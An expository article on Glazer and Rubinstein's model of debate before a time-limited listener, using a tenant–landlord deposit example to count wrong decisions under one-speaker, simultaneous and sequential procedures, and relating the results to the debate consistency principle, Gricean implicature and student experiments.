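# Order of arguments and rebuttals in debates before a listener who can hear only a few arguments

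## What is modelled when two sides argue before a listener with little time?

In economics and game theory, a debate is a way for a decision maker to get information from two people who have it and want opposite decisions, such as two lawyers before a judge. Theorists ask which rules serve the decision maker best: who should speak, in what order, how much each side may say, and what should count as a winning reply. In *Debates and Decisions*, the economists Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) study this question with a model small enough to solve by hand. They distinguish debate from bargaining and war, where the rivals' power largely settles the outcome, and from conversation, where the speakers have a common interest. They aim to show that good rules of debate have features few people would guess, and they don't claim to offer a general theory of debate.

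Suppose a tenant and a landlord are in court over the deposit on a five-room flat. The tenant should get the deposit back if at least three rooms were clean on the last day of the tenancy. The two walked through the flat together that day, and both have dated photographs of every room. The judge has never seen the flat and has time to look at only two photographs.

The judge is the *listener*, who knows nothing about the rooms and wants only to decide correctly. The tenant and the landlord are the *debaters*. They know all the relevant facts, but what they want does not depend on those facts. For example, a tenant who cleaned one room wants the deposit as much as a tenant who cleaned all five.

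### Five aspects, thirty-two states

Glazer and Rubinstein call each of the five facts an *aspect*. An aspect has the value 1 if it favours debater 1 (here the tenant) and 2 if it favours debater 2 (the landlord). A *state* is the full list of values. In the state (1, 1, 2, 2, 1), the first, second and fifth aspects favour the tenant and the other two favour the landlord. The listener chooses between two outcomes, O₁ and O₂, and the right one is whichever most aspects support, which is O₁ in this example.

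In *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, a later expository version of the model, Glazer and Rubinstein assume that each of the five aspects favours either side with probability 1/2, independently of the others. This gives 2⁵ = 32 equally likely states, 16 in which O₁ is right and 16 in which O₂ is. Most are close, since the aspects split three to two in 20 states. They split four to one in 10 states, and all five favour the same side in only 2.

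The rooms are independent and count equally, so a clean kitchen is no evidence about the bathroom and matters no more than a clean bathroom would. If one photograph makes a better reply than another, the reason must therefore lie in the debate rather than in the rooms.

Five is the smallest number of aspects that makes the problem interesting. With three aspects and two arguments, the listener could ask one debater to show two favourable aspects, which is a majority, and would never make a wrong decision.

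### Hard evidence and cheap talk

A debater in this model can only show that an aspect is in their favour. They cannot claim or concede an aspect that favours the other side. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that a debater might not lie because they dislike lying, fear getting caught, or must prove each argument beyond doubt. The deposit case fits the last reason, since the tenant cannot produce a photograph of a clean bathroom if the bathroom was dirty.

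*Hard evidence* is a message that someone can send only if it is true. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) formalises this by treating a message as a set of states, which the sender may use only if it contains the actual state. The tenant's argument "aspect 1 is in my favour" is then the set of 16 states whose first entry is 1. In *cheap talk*, by contrast, the sender can use the same messages whatever the facts are, and sending one does not itself lower the sender's payoff.

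The difference matters a great deal when the speaker always wants the same thing. Suppose the judge would return the deposit on hearing the words "most of the rooms were clean". The tenant would then say them in all 32 states, so they would carry no information and a sensible judge would ignore them. Wolitzky (2024) gives this as a standard case in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT slides on cheap talk: when a sender wants one particular action of two regardless of the state, every equilibrium is uninformative, so talk alone conveys nothing.

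Debaters who must present hard evidence can't lie, but they can leave evidence out. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) uses the example of a lawyer who presents whatever helps the case and tries to keep the rest out of court. The listener therefore has to ask why the debater chose each exhibit.

Real hearings fall somewhere between the two extremes. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, points out that people can and do misrepresent what they know, but that they risk an audit, spend effort doctoring the figures, or simply dislike lying. The five-aspect model is the extreme case in which such deterrents are strong enough that nobody lies.

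### Why the limit on arguments creates the problem

The debate needs designing only because the listener's time is limited. With enough time, the listener could ask the tenant for three photographs of clean rooms and return the deposit if and only if the tenant produced them. This procedure never fails and doesn't need the landlord. A listener who hears nothing can only pick a side, and errs in 16 of the 32 states.

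For comparison, a judge could ignore both parties and inspect rooms personally. Inspecting one room, chosen blindly, reduces the number of states in which the judge errs from 16 to 10. Inspecting a second room leaves the total at 10, because the judge is wrong in only one state out of eight when the two rooms agree but has to guess when they disagree. With three rooms, a judge who goes with the majority of the rooms inspected errs in 6 states.

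So 6 errors remain when the judge chooses the three rooms, but none remain when the tenant chooses three photographs. The tenant knows which rooms are clean and has every reason to show three of them, so failing to do so proves that there are fewer than three. Biased people are worth listening to because their choice of what to show is informative, provided the listener knows what they were trying to do.

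The listener can't take in three arguments, though. Glazer and Rubinstein cap the whole debate at two, reasoning that arguments use up scarce resources. A party in court has to bring a witness, and a scientist has to explain why a finding bears on the hypothesis. Two arguments can never establish a majority of five by their literal content, so anything more the listener learns has to come from how the debaters chose them.

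### Who may speak, and what wins

A debate's design consists of a *procedural rule*, which sets who speaks, when, and what kind of move they can make, and a *persuasion rule*, which assigns a decision to each possible set of arguments. Glazer and Rubinstein consider three procedures, and even in this tiny model there are many possible persuasion rules.

| Procedure | What happens | Possible persuasion rules |
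|---|---|---|
| One-speaker debate | One debater gives two arguments | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 |
| Simultaneous debate | Each debater gives one argument at the same time | 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 |
| Sequential debate | One debater gives an argument, then the other replies with one | 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 |

One speaker can present 10 different pairs of the five aspects, and the persuasion rule must mark each pair as winning or losing. With two speakers there are 5 × 4 = 20 combinations, because the same aspect cannot favour both sides. In a sequential debate the reply is a *counterargument*, and the persuasion rule lists the replies that defeat each opening argument. A debater with no argument to make loses.

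People who design debates between AI systems have to make the same choices. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, often a person, who could not settle it alone and cannot read everything the systems might write. The designers have to decide whether the systems argue in turn or at the same time, how long their arguments may be, and how the judge should treat an unanswered point. They also have to decide how far to tie claims to something the judge can check, since a language model can produce false claims as easily as true ones.

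### One state, worked through

Rooms 1 to 5 are the hall, kitchen, living room, bedroom and bathroom. If the hall and kitchen were clean and the other three rooms were dirty, the state is (1, 1, 2, 2, 2), and the landlord ought to win.

In one sequential debate, the tenant speaks first and the listener follows a persuasion rule that Glazer and Rubinstein use as an illustration. The landlord wins by answering the tenant's room with the next room on the list. The landlord also wins if the tenant says nothing or argues for room 5, which has no next room. Otherwise, the tenant wins.

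The procedure and the rule together turn each state into a different game, because the state determines which moves exist. In much of mechanism design theory, the moves are fixed and the players' preferences vary instead. Here the tenant can show room 1 or 2, and the landlord can show room 3, 4 or 5. If the tenant opens with the kitchen, the landlord answers with the living room and wins. If the tenant opens with the hall, the landlord could win only by showing a dirty kitchen, but the kitchen was clean. The tenant anticipates this, opens with the hall and wrongly gets the deposit.

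The game is *zero-sum*: one debater's gain is exactly the other's loss, since only one of them can get the decision they want. Glazer and Rubinstein use the standard idea of equilibrium to say how such a game ends. *Strategic and extensive games* (Osborne, 2005) defines a *Nash equilibrium* as a combination of actions in which no player can do better by changing only their own action. The *value* of a zero-sum game is the result that each side can guarantee itself whatever the other does. In the game just described, the value is a certain win for the tenant.

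A *mistake* is a state in which the debate leads to the wrong decision when both debaters play optimally, so (1, 1, 2, 2, 2) is a mistake for this rule. The tenant wins whenever two neighbouring rooms on the list were clean, because the first of the pair is then unanswerable. This is wrong in the four states where only two neighbouring rooms were clean. The tenant wrongly loses in one state, (1, 2, 1, 2, 1), where three rooms were clean but no two of them are neighbours. The rule therefore has five mistakes in 32 states, an error probability of 5/32, or about 16%.

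In a simultaneous debate a state can also count as half a mistake. Keep the same five rooms, but let both parties put down a photograph at the same moment. Arrange the numbers in a circle, so that 5 sits next to 1, and let the landlord win if and only if the two photographs show neighbouring rooms. In the state (1, 1, 2, 2, 2) the possibilities are these:

| | Landlord shows 3 | Landlord shows 4 | Landlord shows 5 |
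|---|---|---|---|
| **Tenant shows 1** | tenant wins | tenant wins | landlord wins |
| **Tenant shows 2** | landlord wins | tenant wins | tenant wins |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the tenant were sure to show the hall, the landlord would show the bathroom, and then the tenant would rather show the kitchen, and so on. The game is matching pennies with an extra option that the landlord never wants to use. The only equilibrium is in *mixed strategies*, where players choose at random with set probabilities. The tenant picks 1 or 2 with equal chance, and the landlord picks 3 or 5 with equal chance. Each wins half the time, so the probability of a wrong decision is 1/2 and the state adds half a mistake to the total.

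The best debate is the one with the fewest mistakes over all 32 states. Giving every mistake the same weight is debatable, since denying the deposit to a tenant who cleaned all five rooms seems worse than denying it to one who cleaned three, as Glazer and Rubinstein concede. This objection matters little for the sequential rule above, because all five of its mistakes occur in states that split three to two.

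Oddly, under that rule, if the tenant shows the hall and the landlord replies with the living room, the tenant wins, and the tenant would also win if the rooms were swapped. Neither room is an adequate reply to the other, so neither is the stronger argument. Glazer and Rubinstein use the name *debate consistency principle* for the contrary idea, that one of any two opposed arguments is the stronger, whichever comes first.

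### Whether the listener is bound by the rule

Glazer and Rubinstein model the listener as someone who applies a fixed persuasion rule, not as a player. They imagine a designer who picks the rule before the debate, and debaters who know it and argue accordingly. One can read the rule as something a court announces, but in their expository version they prefer to read it as a set of habits the listener already has for inferring more from an argument than its literal content.

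Both readings assume *commitment*, meaning that the listener follows the rule even when the arguments make another decision look better. For example, a judge who understands how the parties choose their photographs may conclude that a particular pair usually appears when the tenant is in the right, although the rule favours the landlord when that pair is shown.

To check whether a rule would survive without commitment, one makes the listener a third player and looks for a *sequential equilibrium*. This is a set of strategies and beliefs in which each player's plan is the best available at every point where they might have to act, given what they then believe, and in which the beliefs follow from the strategies by the laws of probability. (After a move that nobody expected those laws give no direct answer, and the definition adds a further condition to cover such cases.)

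The same issue arises with a single speaker. In *Evidence Games*, Hart, Kremer and Perry study games in which an informed party chooses which hard evidence to show a judge, who sets a reward. The informed party always wants the reward to be as high as possible. They compare a judge who sets the reward after seeing the evidence with one who commits to a reward policy in advance. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) traces a line of such work back to a 2004 paper by Glazer and Rubinstein. This work studies when the party receiving the evidence gains nothing from being able to commit.

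## How many wrong decisions does each speaking order leave?

For each of the three procedures, Glazer and Rubinstein look for the persuasion rule that makes the fewest mistakes. The best rule for sequential debate makes 3 mistakes in 32 states, the fewest of the three procedures. A single speaker leaves 4, and simultaneous debate leaves the most. The proofs use little more than counting, and they show where each procedure loses information.

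We name each state by the rooms that were clean. In the state {1, 2}, the hall and kitchen were clean and the other three rooms were dirty, so the landlord should win. In {1, 2, 3}, the living room was clean too, so the tenant should win. Nearly all the difficulty comes from the 20 close states, ten with exactly two clean rooms and ten with exactly three.

### One speaker with two photographs

If the tenant shows two clean rooms and the landlord stays silent, a persuasion rule is a list of the pairs of rooms for which the tenant gets the deposit.

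If the judge follows the obvious rule and accepts any pair, every tenant with three or more clean rooms rightly wins, but so does every tenant with exactly two. The judge then makes 10 mistakes, as many as if he had ignored both parties and inspected a single room.

The listener makes fewer mistakes by rejecting some pairs. For example, the listener can accept only neighbouring rooms on the list: {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} or {4, 5}. This leaves the same 5 mistakes as when the landlord had to answer each room with the next one on the list, because under both rules the tenant wins exactly when two neighbouring rooms were clean. If the listener treats the list as a circle and also accepts {1, 5}, there are still 5 mistakes, but they all favour the tenant. Any three rooms on a circle of five include two neighbours, so a tenant who deserves the deposit always gets it.

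The best rule divides the rooms into two groups. Suppose the hall, kitchen and living room (rooms 1 to 3) are at the front of the flat, and the bedroom and bathroom (rooms 4 and 5) are at the back. The listener returns the deposit if the tenant shows two clean rooms from the same group, but not if the tenant shows one from each. A tenant with three clean rooms can always get the deposit back, because at least two of them must be in the same group. The rule makes mistakes only in the four states where the tenant has just two clean rooms and both are in the same group: {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {4, 5}.

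Taken literally, two clean front rooms are no better evidence about the flat than one clean front room and one clean back room. The rule works because every tenant with three clean rooms can pass the test, while six of the ten possible tenants with two clean rooms can't.

No rule for a single speaker leaves fewer than 4 mistakes. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) give a short proof in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*. A tenant whose hall (1), kitchen (2) and living room (3) were clean can show photographs of any of three pairs of rooms. If the listener rejects all three pairs, {1, 2, 3} is a mistake. If the listener accepts one of them, say the hall and kitchen, a tenant with only those two rooms clean can show the same photographs and wrongly win. So at least one of the four states {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} must be a mistake.

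The same reasoning applies to each of the ten states with three clean rooms, which gives ten groups of four states with at least one mistake in each. A state with three clean rooms belongs to only one of these groups. A state with two clean rooms belongs to three, because there are three ways to add a third room. Therefore

(mistakes with three clean rooms) + 3 × (mistakes with two clean rooms) ≥ 10.

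With three mistakes in total, the left side is at most 9. The listener must make at least four.

In the 2001 paper, Glazer and Rubinstein add that the division into three and two is the only rule that achieves this, apart from renumbering the rooms or letting the landlord be the speaker. The inequality explains most of this. If only three of the four mistakes had two clean rooms, the left side would be exactly 10, so no group could contain two mistakes. But two pairs that share a room, such as {1, 2} and {1, 3}, are always in a common group, and three pairs that share no room would need six rooms, but there are only five. So all four mistakes must be accepted pairs, and every set of three rooms must contain one of them. Splitting the rooms into three and two is the only way to do that with four pairs.

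Glazer and Rubinstein prove that, with a single speaker, the listener cannot do better by tossing a coin over doubtful pairs. Suppose the listener accepts certain pairs with probability 1/2, and consider all the states in which that is the best chance the tenant can get. If the tenant deserves to win in at least half of those states, always accepting those pairs adds no mistakes on average. Otherwise, always rejecting them is better. The same step removes any other coin toss, one probability at a time, without adding to the expected number of mistakes.

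Chevaleyre and Maudet, in *Natural Rules for Optimal Debates*, extend the one-speaker case to more aspects. They find that accepting whatever arguments the speaker gives is a poor rule unless the speaker can give nearly enough of them to prove a majority. Grouping the aspects still helps. In trials with 21 aspects and three arguments, the listener did best with seven groups of three, where the speaker had to give arguments covering every aspect in one group. They describe these results as preliminary and did not find good general bounds on the error.

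### Both sides at once

Under the circle rule for simultaneous debate, the landlord wins if the two photographs show neighbouring rooms. A tenant with three clean rooms in a row is sure to win. With {1, 2, 3}, the tenant shows the kitchen (room 2), and the landlord has no dirty room next to it. The landlord is sure to win if the tenant has only two clean rooms and they are not neighbours. For example, with {1, 3}, the landlord shows the kitchen, which is next to both.

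In ten states, neither side has a sure winning move and the outcome is a coin toss, as it was in {1, 2}. In five of these states, the only clean rooms are two neighbours. In the other five, three rooms are clean but not in a row, as in {1, 2, 4}. A coin toss gives the wrong decision half the time, so the ten states add 5 wrong decisions on average.

Glazer and Rubinstein state that simultaneous debates leave at least 5 wrong decisions, and *Sequential versus simultaneous debates*, Blanchenay's (2010) lecture slides on their paper, repeats the figure. However, the following rule leaves slightly fewer.

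| Landlord shows | Landlord wins if the tenant shows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| 2 | 1 or 3 |
| 3 | 1 or 4 |
| 4 | 1 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 2 |

The wrong side is certain to win in two states. In {4, 5} the tenant shows the bathroom, which only a dirty bedroom would beat, and the bedroom was clean. In {2, 3, 4} the landlord shows the hall, which beats all three of the tenant's rooms. A coin toss decides five more states: {2, 5}, {3, 5}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 5} and {2, 3, 5}. The right side is certain to win in the other 25. Counting each coin toss as half a wrong decision, the total is 2 + 5/2 = 4½.

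Glazer and Rubinstein miss this in their published proof because of an arithmetic error. They first count every close state as half a mistake. When a state turns out to be a certain mistake, they add a whole mistake without subtracting the half, so the state counts as 1½ mistakes.

With that corrected, their method shows that 4½ is the true minimum. Each argument's score is the number of opposing arguments it beats. The two debaters have ten arguments between them, and the scores add up to 20, because there are 20 possible combinations of photographs and each has one winner. An argument with a score of 4 is unbeatable, so the debater who has it would win in every state where it is available, including five in which they should lose. A rule with fewer than 5 mistakes therefore gives no argument a score above 3.

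Now count each of the 20 close states as half a mistake, for a starting total of 10, and see how much the arguments can save:

- An argument with a score of 2 gives its owner one sure win that they deserve, in the state where the opponent has only the two arguments it beats. This saves half a mistake.
- An argument with a score of 3 gives its owner three sure wins that they deserve. It also gives them one that they don't deserve, in the state where the opponent has exactly the three arguments it beats. On balance it saves one mistake.
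- An argument with a score of 0 or 1 saves nothing.

So an argument with a score of at least 1 saves half of the amount by which its score exceeds 1. If all ten arguments score at least 1, together they save at most half of 20 − 10, which is 5, and at least 5 mistakes remain. An argument that never wins, like the tenant's photograph of the hall in the table above, leaves more wins for the others and allows them to save another half a mistake. A second argument that never wins doesn't help, because several of the remaining arguments then secure the same states, so their savings overlap and at least 5 mistakes remain again.

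The correction doesn't change the ranking. Even with the best rule, simultaneous debate is worse than listening to one party.

### Letting the second speaker reply

For a sequential debate that the tenant opens, Glazer and Rubinstein give the following rule. The last column follows from the first two.

| Tenant opens with | Landlord wins by replying with | The opening is a sure win if these rooms were clean |
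|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 | 2, 3, 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3, 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 | 2, 4, 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 | 1, 4, 5 |

In the second row, the tenant opens with the kitchen, and the landlord can answer only with a photograph of a dirty living room or a dirty bathroom. The tenant can therefore win with this opening exactly when all three rooms (2, 3 and 5) were clean. In general, an opening works when the tenant's room and every room the landlord could use to answer it were clean. The tenant wins the debate in any state where every room in at least one of the five sets in the last column was clean.

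This makes it easy to find the mistakes. Two of the sets have only two rooms, so the tenant wrongly wins in {1, 2} and {3, 4}. The tenant loses in all the other states with two or fewer clean rooms, which is right. For the ten states with exactly three clean rooms, the winning openings are:

| Clean rooms | Winning opening |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 3 |
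| 1, 3, 5 | none |
| 1, 4, 5 | 5 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 5 | 2 |
| 2, 4, 5 | 4 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 3 |

The exception is {1, 3, 5}. The landlord can answer the hall with the kitchen, and can answer either the living room or the bathroom with the bedroom. A tenant with four or five clean rooms always has a winning opening. So there are 3 mistakes, two in the tenant's favour and one in the landlord's. *More on Glazer and Rubinstein on debates* (2011), a blog post that lists winning openings for the different states, has the same three mistakes.

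The post also points out that the landlord wins after only 8 of the 20 possible combinations of photographs. The states are still split almost evenly, with the tenant winning in 17 and the landlord in 15. The landlord needs fewer winning combinations because the landlord sees the opening before choosing a reply.

Part of the rule looks odd. Arguments about the living room and the hall do not rebut each other in either order, so the rule violates the debate consistency principle, as every optimal rule does.

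### Why a reply cannot do better than three

Under any persuasion rule, each of the tenant's five openings has one set of rooms that must all have been clean for that opening to guarantee a win. The listener can choose these sets, but there can be at most five.

If a set had only one room, the tenant could win by showing that room, whatever the landlord showed. The tenant would then wrongly win in five states: the one where only that room was clean and the four where exactly one other room was also clean. Any rule with fewer than five mistakes therefore can't have a set with only one room.

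A set with two rooms causes one mistake, in the state where only those two rooms were clean. In return, it gives the tenant a deserved win in three of the ten states with exactly three clean rooms. A set with three rooms causes no mistake but covers only one of those ten states, and a larger set covers none. The proof goes through the possible numbers of two-room sets:

- With no two-room sets, the five openings cover at most five of the ten states. At least 5 mistakes remain.
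- With one, the tenant wins in at most 3 + 4 = 7 of the ten states. The three that are left and the one undeserved win make 4 mistakes.
- With two, the tenant wins in at most 6 + 3 = 9 of them. The one that is left and the two undeserved wins make 3.
- With three or more, there are at least 3 undeserved wins.

The rule in the table has two two-room sets and is as good as that case allows. The last case suggests there may be another optimal rule, with three two-room sets and no undeserved losses. In their expository version, Glazer and Rubinstein mention a second optimal rule that is not just a renumbering of the first.

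Changing a single entry in the first table gives one such rule. If the landlord can answer the bathroom only with the hall, and no longer with the bedroom, the last set in the table shrinks from {1, 4, 5} to {1, 5}. A tenant with {1, 3, 5} can now open with the bathroom and win, since the hall was clean, so the old mistake against the tenant disappears. The tenant still wins in {1, 4, 5}. But a tenant with only the hall and bathroom clean can use the same opening and wrongly win. There are still 3 mistakes, in {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {1, 5}, and all favour the tenant.

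The two rules are equally good only because the model weights every mistake equally. If wrongly keeping a deposit is worse than wrongly returning one, the second rule is better, because a tenant who deserves the deposit never loses it. The proof also shows that at least two of the three mistakes must favour whoever opens, since an optimal rule needs at least two sets of two rooms. A court that prefers mistakes that favour the landlord should therefore let the landlord open and the tenant reply.

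### Letting the opening decide who speaks next

The two-argument limit allows one more arrangement, in which the tenant's opening determines who gives the second argument. Suppose a tenant who opens with the hall must also show the kitchen or the bathroom to win. After any other opening, the landlord replies and the original table applies.

The three mistakes are {1, 2} and {1, 5}, where the tenant can now win by starting with the hall, and {3, 4}, where the tenant can win by starting with the living room. Every state with three or more clean rooms contains one of these pairs or one of the sets {2, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 5}, so the tenant never wrongly loses.

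Glazer and Rubinstein report that 3 is also the minimum for this kind of debate, and leave the proof to the reader. It needs only a small addition to the earlier count. An opening that the tenant has to follow up can now supply several winning pairs, while an opening that the landlord answers supplies only one set. Each pair still causes a mistake, so a rule with only 2 mistakes could have at most two pairs. If the pairs come from different openings, the earlier argument applies unchanged. If they come from the same opening, they share a room and together cover only five of the ten states with three clean rooms. The other four openings can cover at most one more each, for a total of nine, so at least one state is left uncovered and is a third mistake.

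So the listener gains nothing from the extra flexibility. But the mixed procedure can reach the best possible total without the landlord replying to every opening.

### What the reply adds

| Procedure | Fewest mistakes out of 32 | Probability of a mistake | Whom the mistakes favour under the best rules above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One speaker | 4 | 12.5% | The speaker, every time |
| Simultaneous | 4½ (5 with the circle rule) | 14.1% | The tenant for 2, the landlord for 2½ |
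| Sequential | 3 | 9.4% | The opener, two or three times |
| Mixed | 3 | 9.4% | The opener, three times |

A single speaker's two photographs prove that two rooms were clean. A tenant with only those two rooms clean can show the same photographs, so every winning pair leads to a wrong decision. In a sequential debate, the listener also learns from the photographs that the landlord fails to produce. Suppose the tenant opens with the kitchen and the landlord replies with the hall. The landlord would have won by showing a dirty living room or a dirty bathroom, so both must have been clean. With the kitchen, that makes three clean rooms, though the tenant has shown only one. Blanchenay says this makes it easier for the debater who is right to "corner" the other.

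The listener can't test every possible majority in this way. A rule with no mistakes would need a separate winning set for each of the ten ways to have three clean rooms, but the tenant has only five openings. The best rules make up the difference by using two-room sets, but each of these also lets the tenant win a case they should lose.

Keeping the best sequential table but making both parties show their photographs at the same moment shows how much the order itself matters. The tenant still wrongly wins in {1, 2} and {3, 4}, because no photograph beats the right opening there. The landlord now has to guess in five states where they deserve to win: {1, 3}, {1, 5}, {2, 3}, {2, 5} and {4, 5}. In {2, 3}, for example, the bathroom beats the kitchen and the bedroom beats the living room, but no single photograph beats both. The landlord also has to guess in {1, 3, 5}, where the tenant now gets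 half of the wins they deserve. The total rises from 3 to 2 + 5/2 + 1/2 = 5.

Taking turns reduces wrong decisions only if the persuasion rule suits it. With the circle rule, letting the landlord reply after seeing the tenant's photograph leaves the total at 5 wrong decisions. The landlord now wins all ten states that used to be coin tosses, which is right in the five with two clean rooms and wrong in the five with three. To offset the landlord's advantage of speaking last, the listener has to make some openings harder to answer, as the best table does.

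Blanchenay compares these results with a different model, from work in progress by Levy and Razin, in which speaking in turn can magnify an advantage unrelated to being right. A decision maker has two slots of attention, and two debaters bid for them, paying their bids whether or not they win. One debater's option takes one slot to explain and the other's takes both. If they bid for both slots at once, the simple option wins with probability 3/4. If they bid for one slot at a time and see who won the first, the simple option always wins. The debater with the complicated option never bids, because winning the first slot would only lead to expensive bidding for the second. (This assumes that each debater would rather see the other's option chosen than none at all.) The model has no correct option, so its result concerns who gains from the order, not accuracy.

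Glazer and Rubinstein say they are not offering a general theory of debate, and these totals apply only to the case of five aspects and two arguments. Chevaleyre and Maudet studied larger numbers of aspects, but only with a single speaker, and left sequential debate for later work.

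## Why should a rebuttal have to address the point it answers?

Under the best sequential rule, how much a photograph counts depends on what it answers. A photograph of a dirty bedroom defeats the tenant's photograph of a clean living room but not one of a clean hall, although all five rooms count equally. Many people would call that unfair, since evidence should presumably be equally strong whatever it answers.

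The debate consistency principle reflects the intuition that one of any two opposed arguments is stronger, regardless of which comes first. Glazer and Rubinstein's 2001 version rules out pairs of arguments in which neither defeats the other. Their expository version also rules out pairs in which each defeats the other, where whoever speaks last would win.

The first of the two optimal rules in the previous section breaks the principle in both ways. In six of the ten pairs of rooms, the same room wins in either order. The bedroom and the bathroom defeat each other, so the landlord wins by replying to either with the other. In the remaining three pairs (hall and living room, hall and bedroom, living room and bathroom), neither room defeats the other, so the tenant wins by going first. Even the six pairs with a consistent winner don't form a ranking, because the kitchen beats the hall, the hall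 beats the bathroom, and the bathroom beats the kitchen.

### Too few winning replies

We can prove by counting that every optimal rule breaks the principle. A *winning reply* is one that defeats the opening it answers. The principle requires a winning reply in at least one direction for each of the ten pairs of rooms, so a rule that follows it has at least ten winning replies.

An optimal rule has fewer. The set of rooms that makes an opening a sure win contains the opening room and every room that could defeat it, so a two-room set means one winning reply and a three-room set means two. By the earlier count, an optimal rule has either two or three two-room sets:

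- With two, the pairs cover at most six of the ten states with exactly three clean rooms, and the other three openings must bring the total to nine, which takes a three-room set for each. The number of winning replies is 2 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 8.
- With three, the listener can't afford any undeserved losses. Three pairs drawn from five rooms must overlap somewhere, so they cover at most eight of the ten states, and the other two openings must each cover one of the last two. The number of winning replies is 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7.

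Eight winning replies can't serve ten pairs, so in at least two pairs neither room defeats the other.

The principle also forces the listener to make at least 5 mistakes. It requires an average of two winning replies per opening. If every opening has exactly two, the openings cover at most five of the ten close states that the tenant should win, which leaves at least 5 mistakes. If the listener cuts one opening to a single winning reply, that opening covers three close states instead of one, but it also creates an undeserved win, and another opening has to take on a third winning reply and no longer covers any close state. The number of mistakes therefore doesn't fall. Doing the same to a second opening doesn't help either, because the principle requires one of the two rooms to defeat the other, which makes their two-room sets overlap. An opening with no winning reply causes 5 mistakes by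 itself.

So a listener who follows a consistent rule makes at least 5 mistakes, and can achieve 5 by arranging the rooms in a circle and letting each room lose to the next two. But a listener who hears only the tenant can get down to 4, so one who insists on consistency would do better not to hear the landlord at all.

### A distant reply as an admission

One reason to require a rebuttal to address the point it answers is that the listener can then learn from a rebuttal that doesn't. Suppose the tenant shows a photograph of a clean hall, and everyone knows that the right reply is a photograph of a dirty kitchen. If the landlord shows a dirty living room instead, the listener can infer that the kitchen was clean, because the landlord would have shown a dirty kitchen if they could. The living room is a poor reply for this reason, even though it is good evidence in itself.

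A listener can also draw this kind of inference when there is only one speaker. In *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, Fishman and Hagerty (1990) study a party who can prove only some of what they know. They show that, under certain circumstances, restricting the party's choice of what to disclose makes the disclosure more informative. Glazer and Rubinstein, who consider this work the closest in spirit to their own, describe a version in which a speaker has several equally reliable signals about whether the state is high or low, wants the listener to believe it is high, and may show only one. The best rule puts the signals in order, so that if the speaker shows the third, for example, the listener infers that the first two were unfavourable.

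For example, suppose a used car is equally likely to be good or bad. The seller has three independent inspection reports, each of which is right two times out of three, and may show the buyer one. If any favourable report will do, a buyer who sees one should think the car is good with probability 58%. If the buyer expects to see the first report whenever it is favourable, then the second whenever that is favourable, the probabilities are:

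| What the seller shows | Probability that the car is good |
|---|---|
| First report | 67% |
| Second report | 50% |
| Third report | 33% |
| No favourable report | 11% |

The third report is as reliable as the first, yet showing it makes the buyer more pessimistic than before the seller spoke. The average probability the buyer gives to the wrong answer falls from about 44% to 42%. This gain is small, but the seller still shows only one report.

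A debate doesn't need a single order fixed in advance. The opening argument can determine which reply the listener expects, and therefore which facts the listener can infer from a different reply.

### Why this is not ordinary conversation

People constantly infer more from a remark than its literal content, and the philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of how they do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, his *cooperative principle* is that speakers should contribute what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires. Under his more specific maxims, they should be as informative as necessary, try to be truthful and be relevant. An *implicature* is what a listener infers by assuming that the speaker follows such norms.

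*Strategic conversation* (Asher and Lascarides, 2013) sets out the reasoning for a simple case. Someone asks whether all the students passed, and the answer is "Some passed." The questioner assumes the speaker wants to give a true and complete answer. "All of them passed" would have been that answer if it were true. The speaker didn't say it, so presumably doesn't believe it.

The first step of this reasoning fails in a debate, because the landlord does not want to help the judge find out how many rooms were clean. Glazer and Rubinstein therefore say that the cooperative principle "makes no sense in the context of a debate". A listener has to consider that the debater may be trying to manipulate them.

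The rest of the reasoning also applies to a debate, except that the speaker would have said the stronger thing to win rather than to help. In both cases, the listener learns from the fact that they didn't say it. The debate version also assumes that the debater knew the missing fact, could prove it, and realised that the listener was waiting for it. If the landlord had lost the photograph of a dirty kitchen, the judge would draw the wrong conclusion.

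Asher and Lascarides discuss a court case that shows what can go wrong when a listener settles for a reply that is only roughly on the point. A prosecutor asked a Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and Bronston replied that the company had had one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, and it suggested that he had never had a personal account, which was false. His conviction for perjury did not survive the US Supreme Court. Under a rule like Glazer and Rubinstein's, the listener would have treated his failure to say "no" as an admission and learned the truth. (A criminal court may have good reasons not to use such a rule.)

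Linguists disagree about how much cooperation such inferences need. Asher and Lascarides point out that people still take Bronston's reply as a "no" even when they know he doesn't intend to help the prosecutor, and they argue that Grice's principles can't explain this. They propose that speakers with opposed interests often make the moves a cooperative speaker would make, and that the resulting implicatures are real but unsafe to rely on. *Indirect answers and cooperation*, a commentary on their earlier work, argues that linguistic cooperation remains essential even when the speakers want different things. The debate model leaves some room for that view, since the tenant and the landlord want opposite decisions but must share an understanding of what counts as an answer.

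### Do people judge replies this way?

Glazer and Rubinstein put several such cases to students at Tel Aviv University. In one, the students imagined a public debate about whether education had improved in most of the world's capitals. The opponent had just proved that it had got worse in Bangkok. The students had equally solid evidence of improvement in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo and Brussels, but time to present only one city. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam instead, 78% of a second group of 62 students chose Brussels.

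Geography might matter here, because schools in neighbouring countries could improve or decline together. Glazer and Rubinstein therefore asked another 58 students about two television channels. For each weekday, an expert had reported which channel was better. The opponent quoted Tuesday's report, which favoured channel A, and the student could answer with Wednesday's or Thursday's, both of which favoured channel B. About 69% thought Wednesday's report was the better answer.

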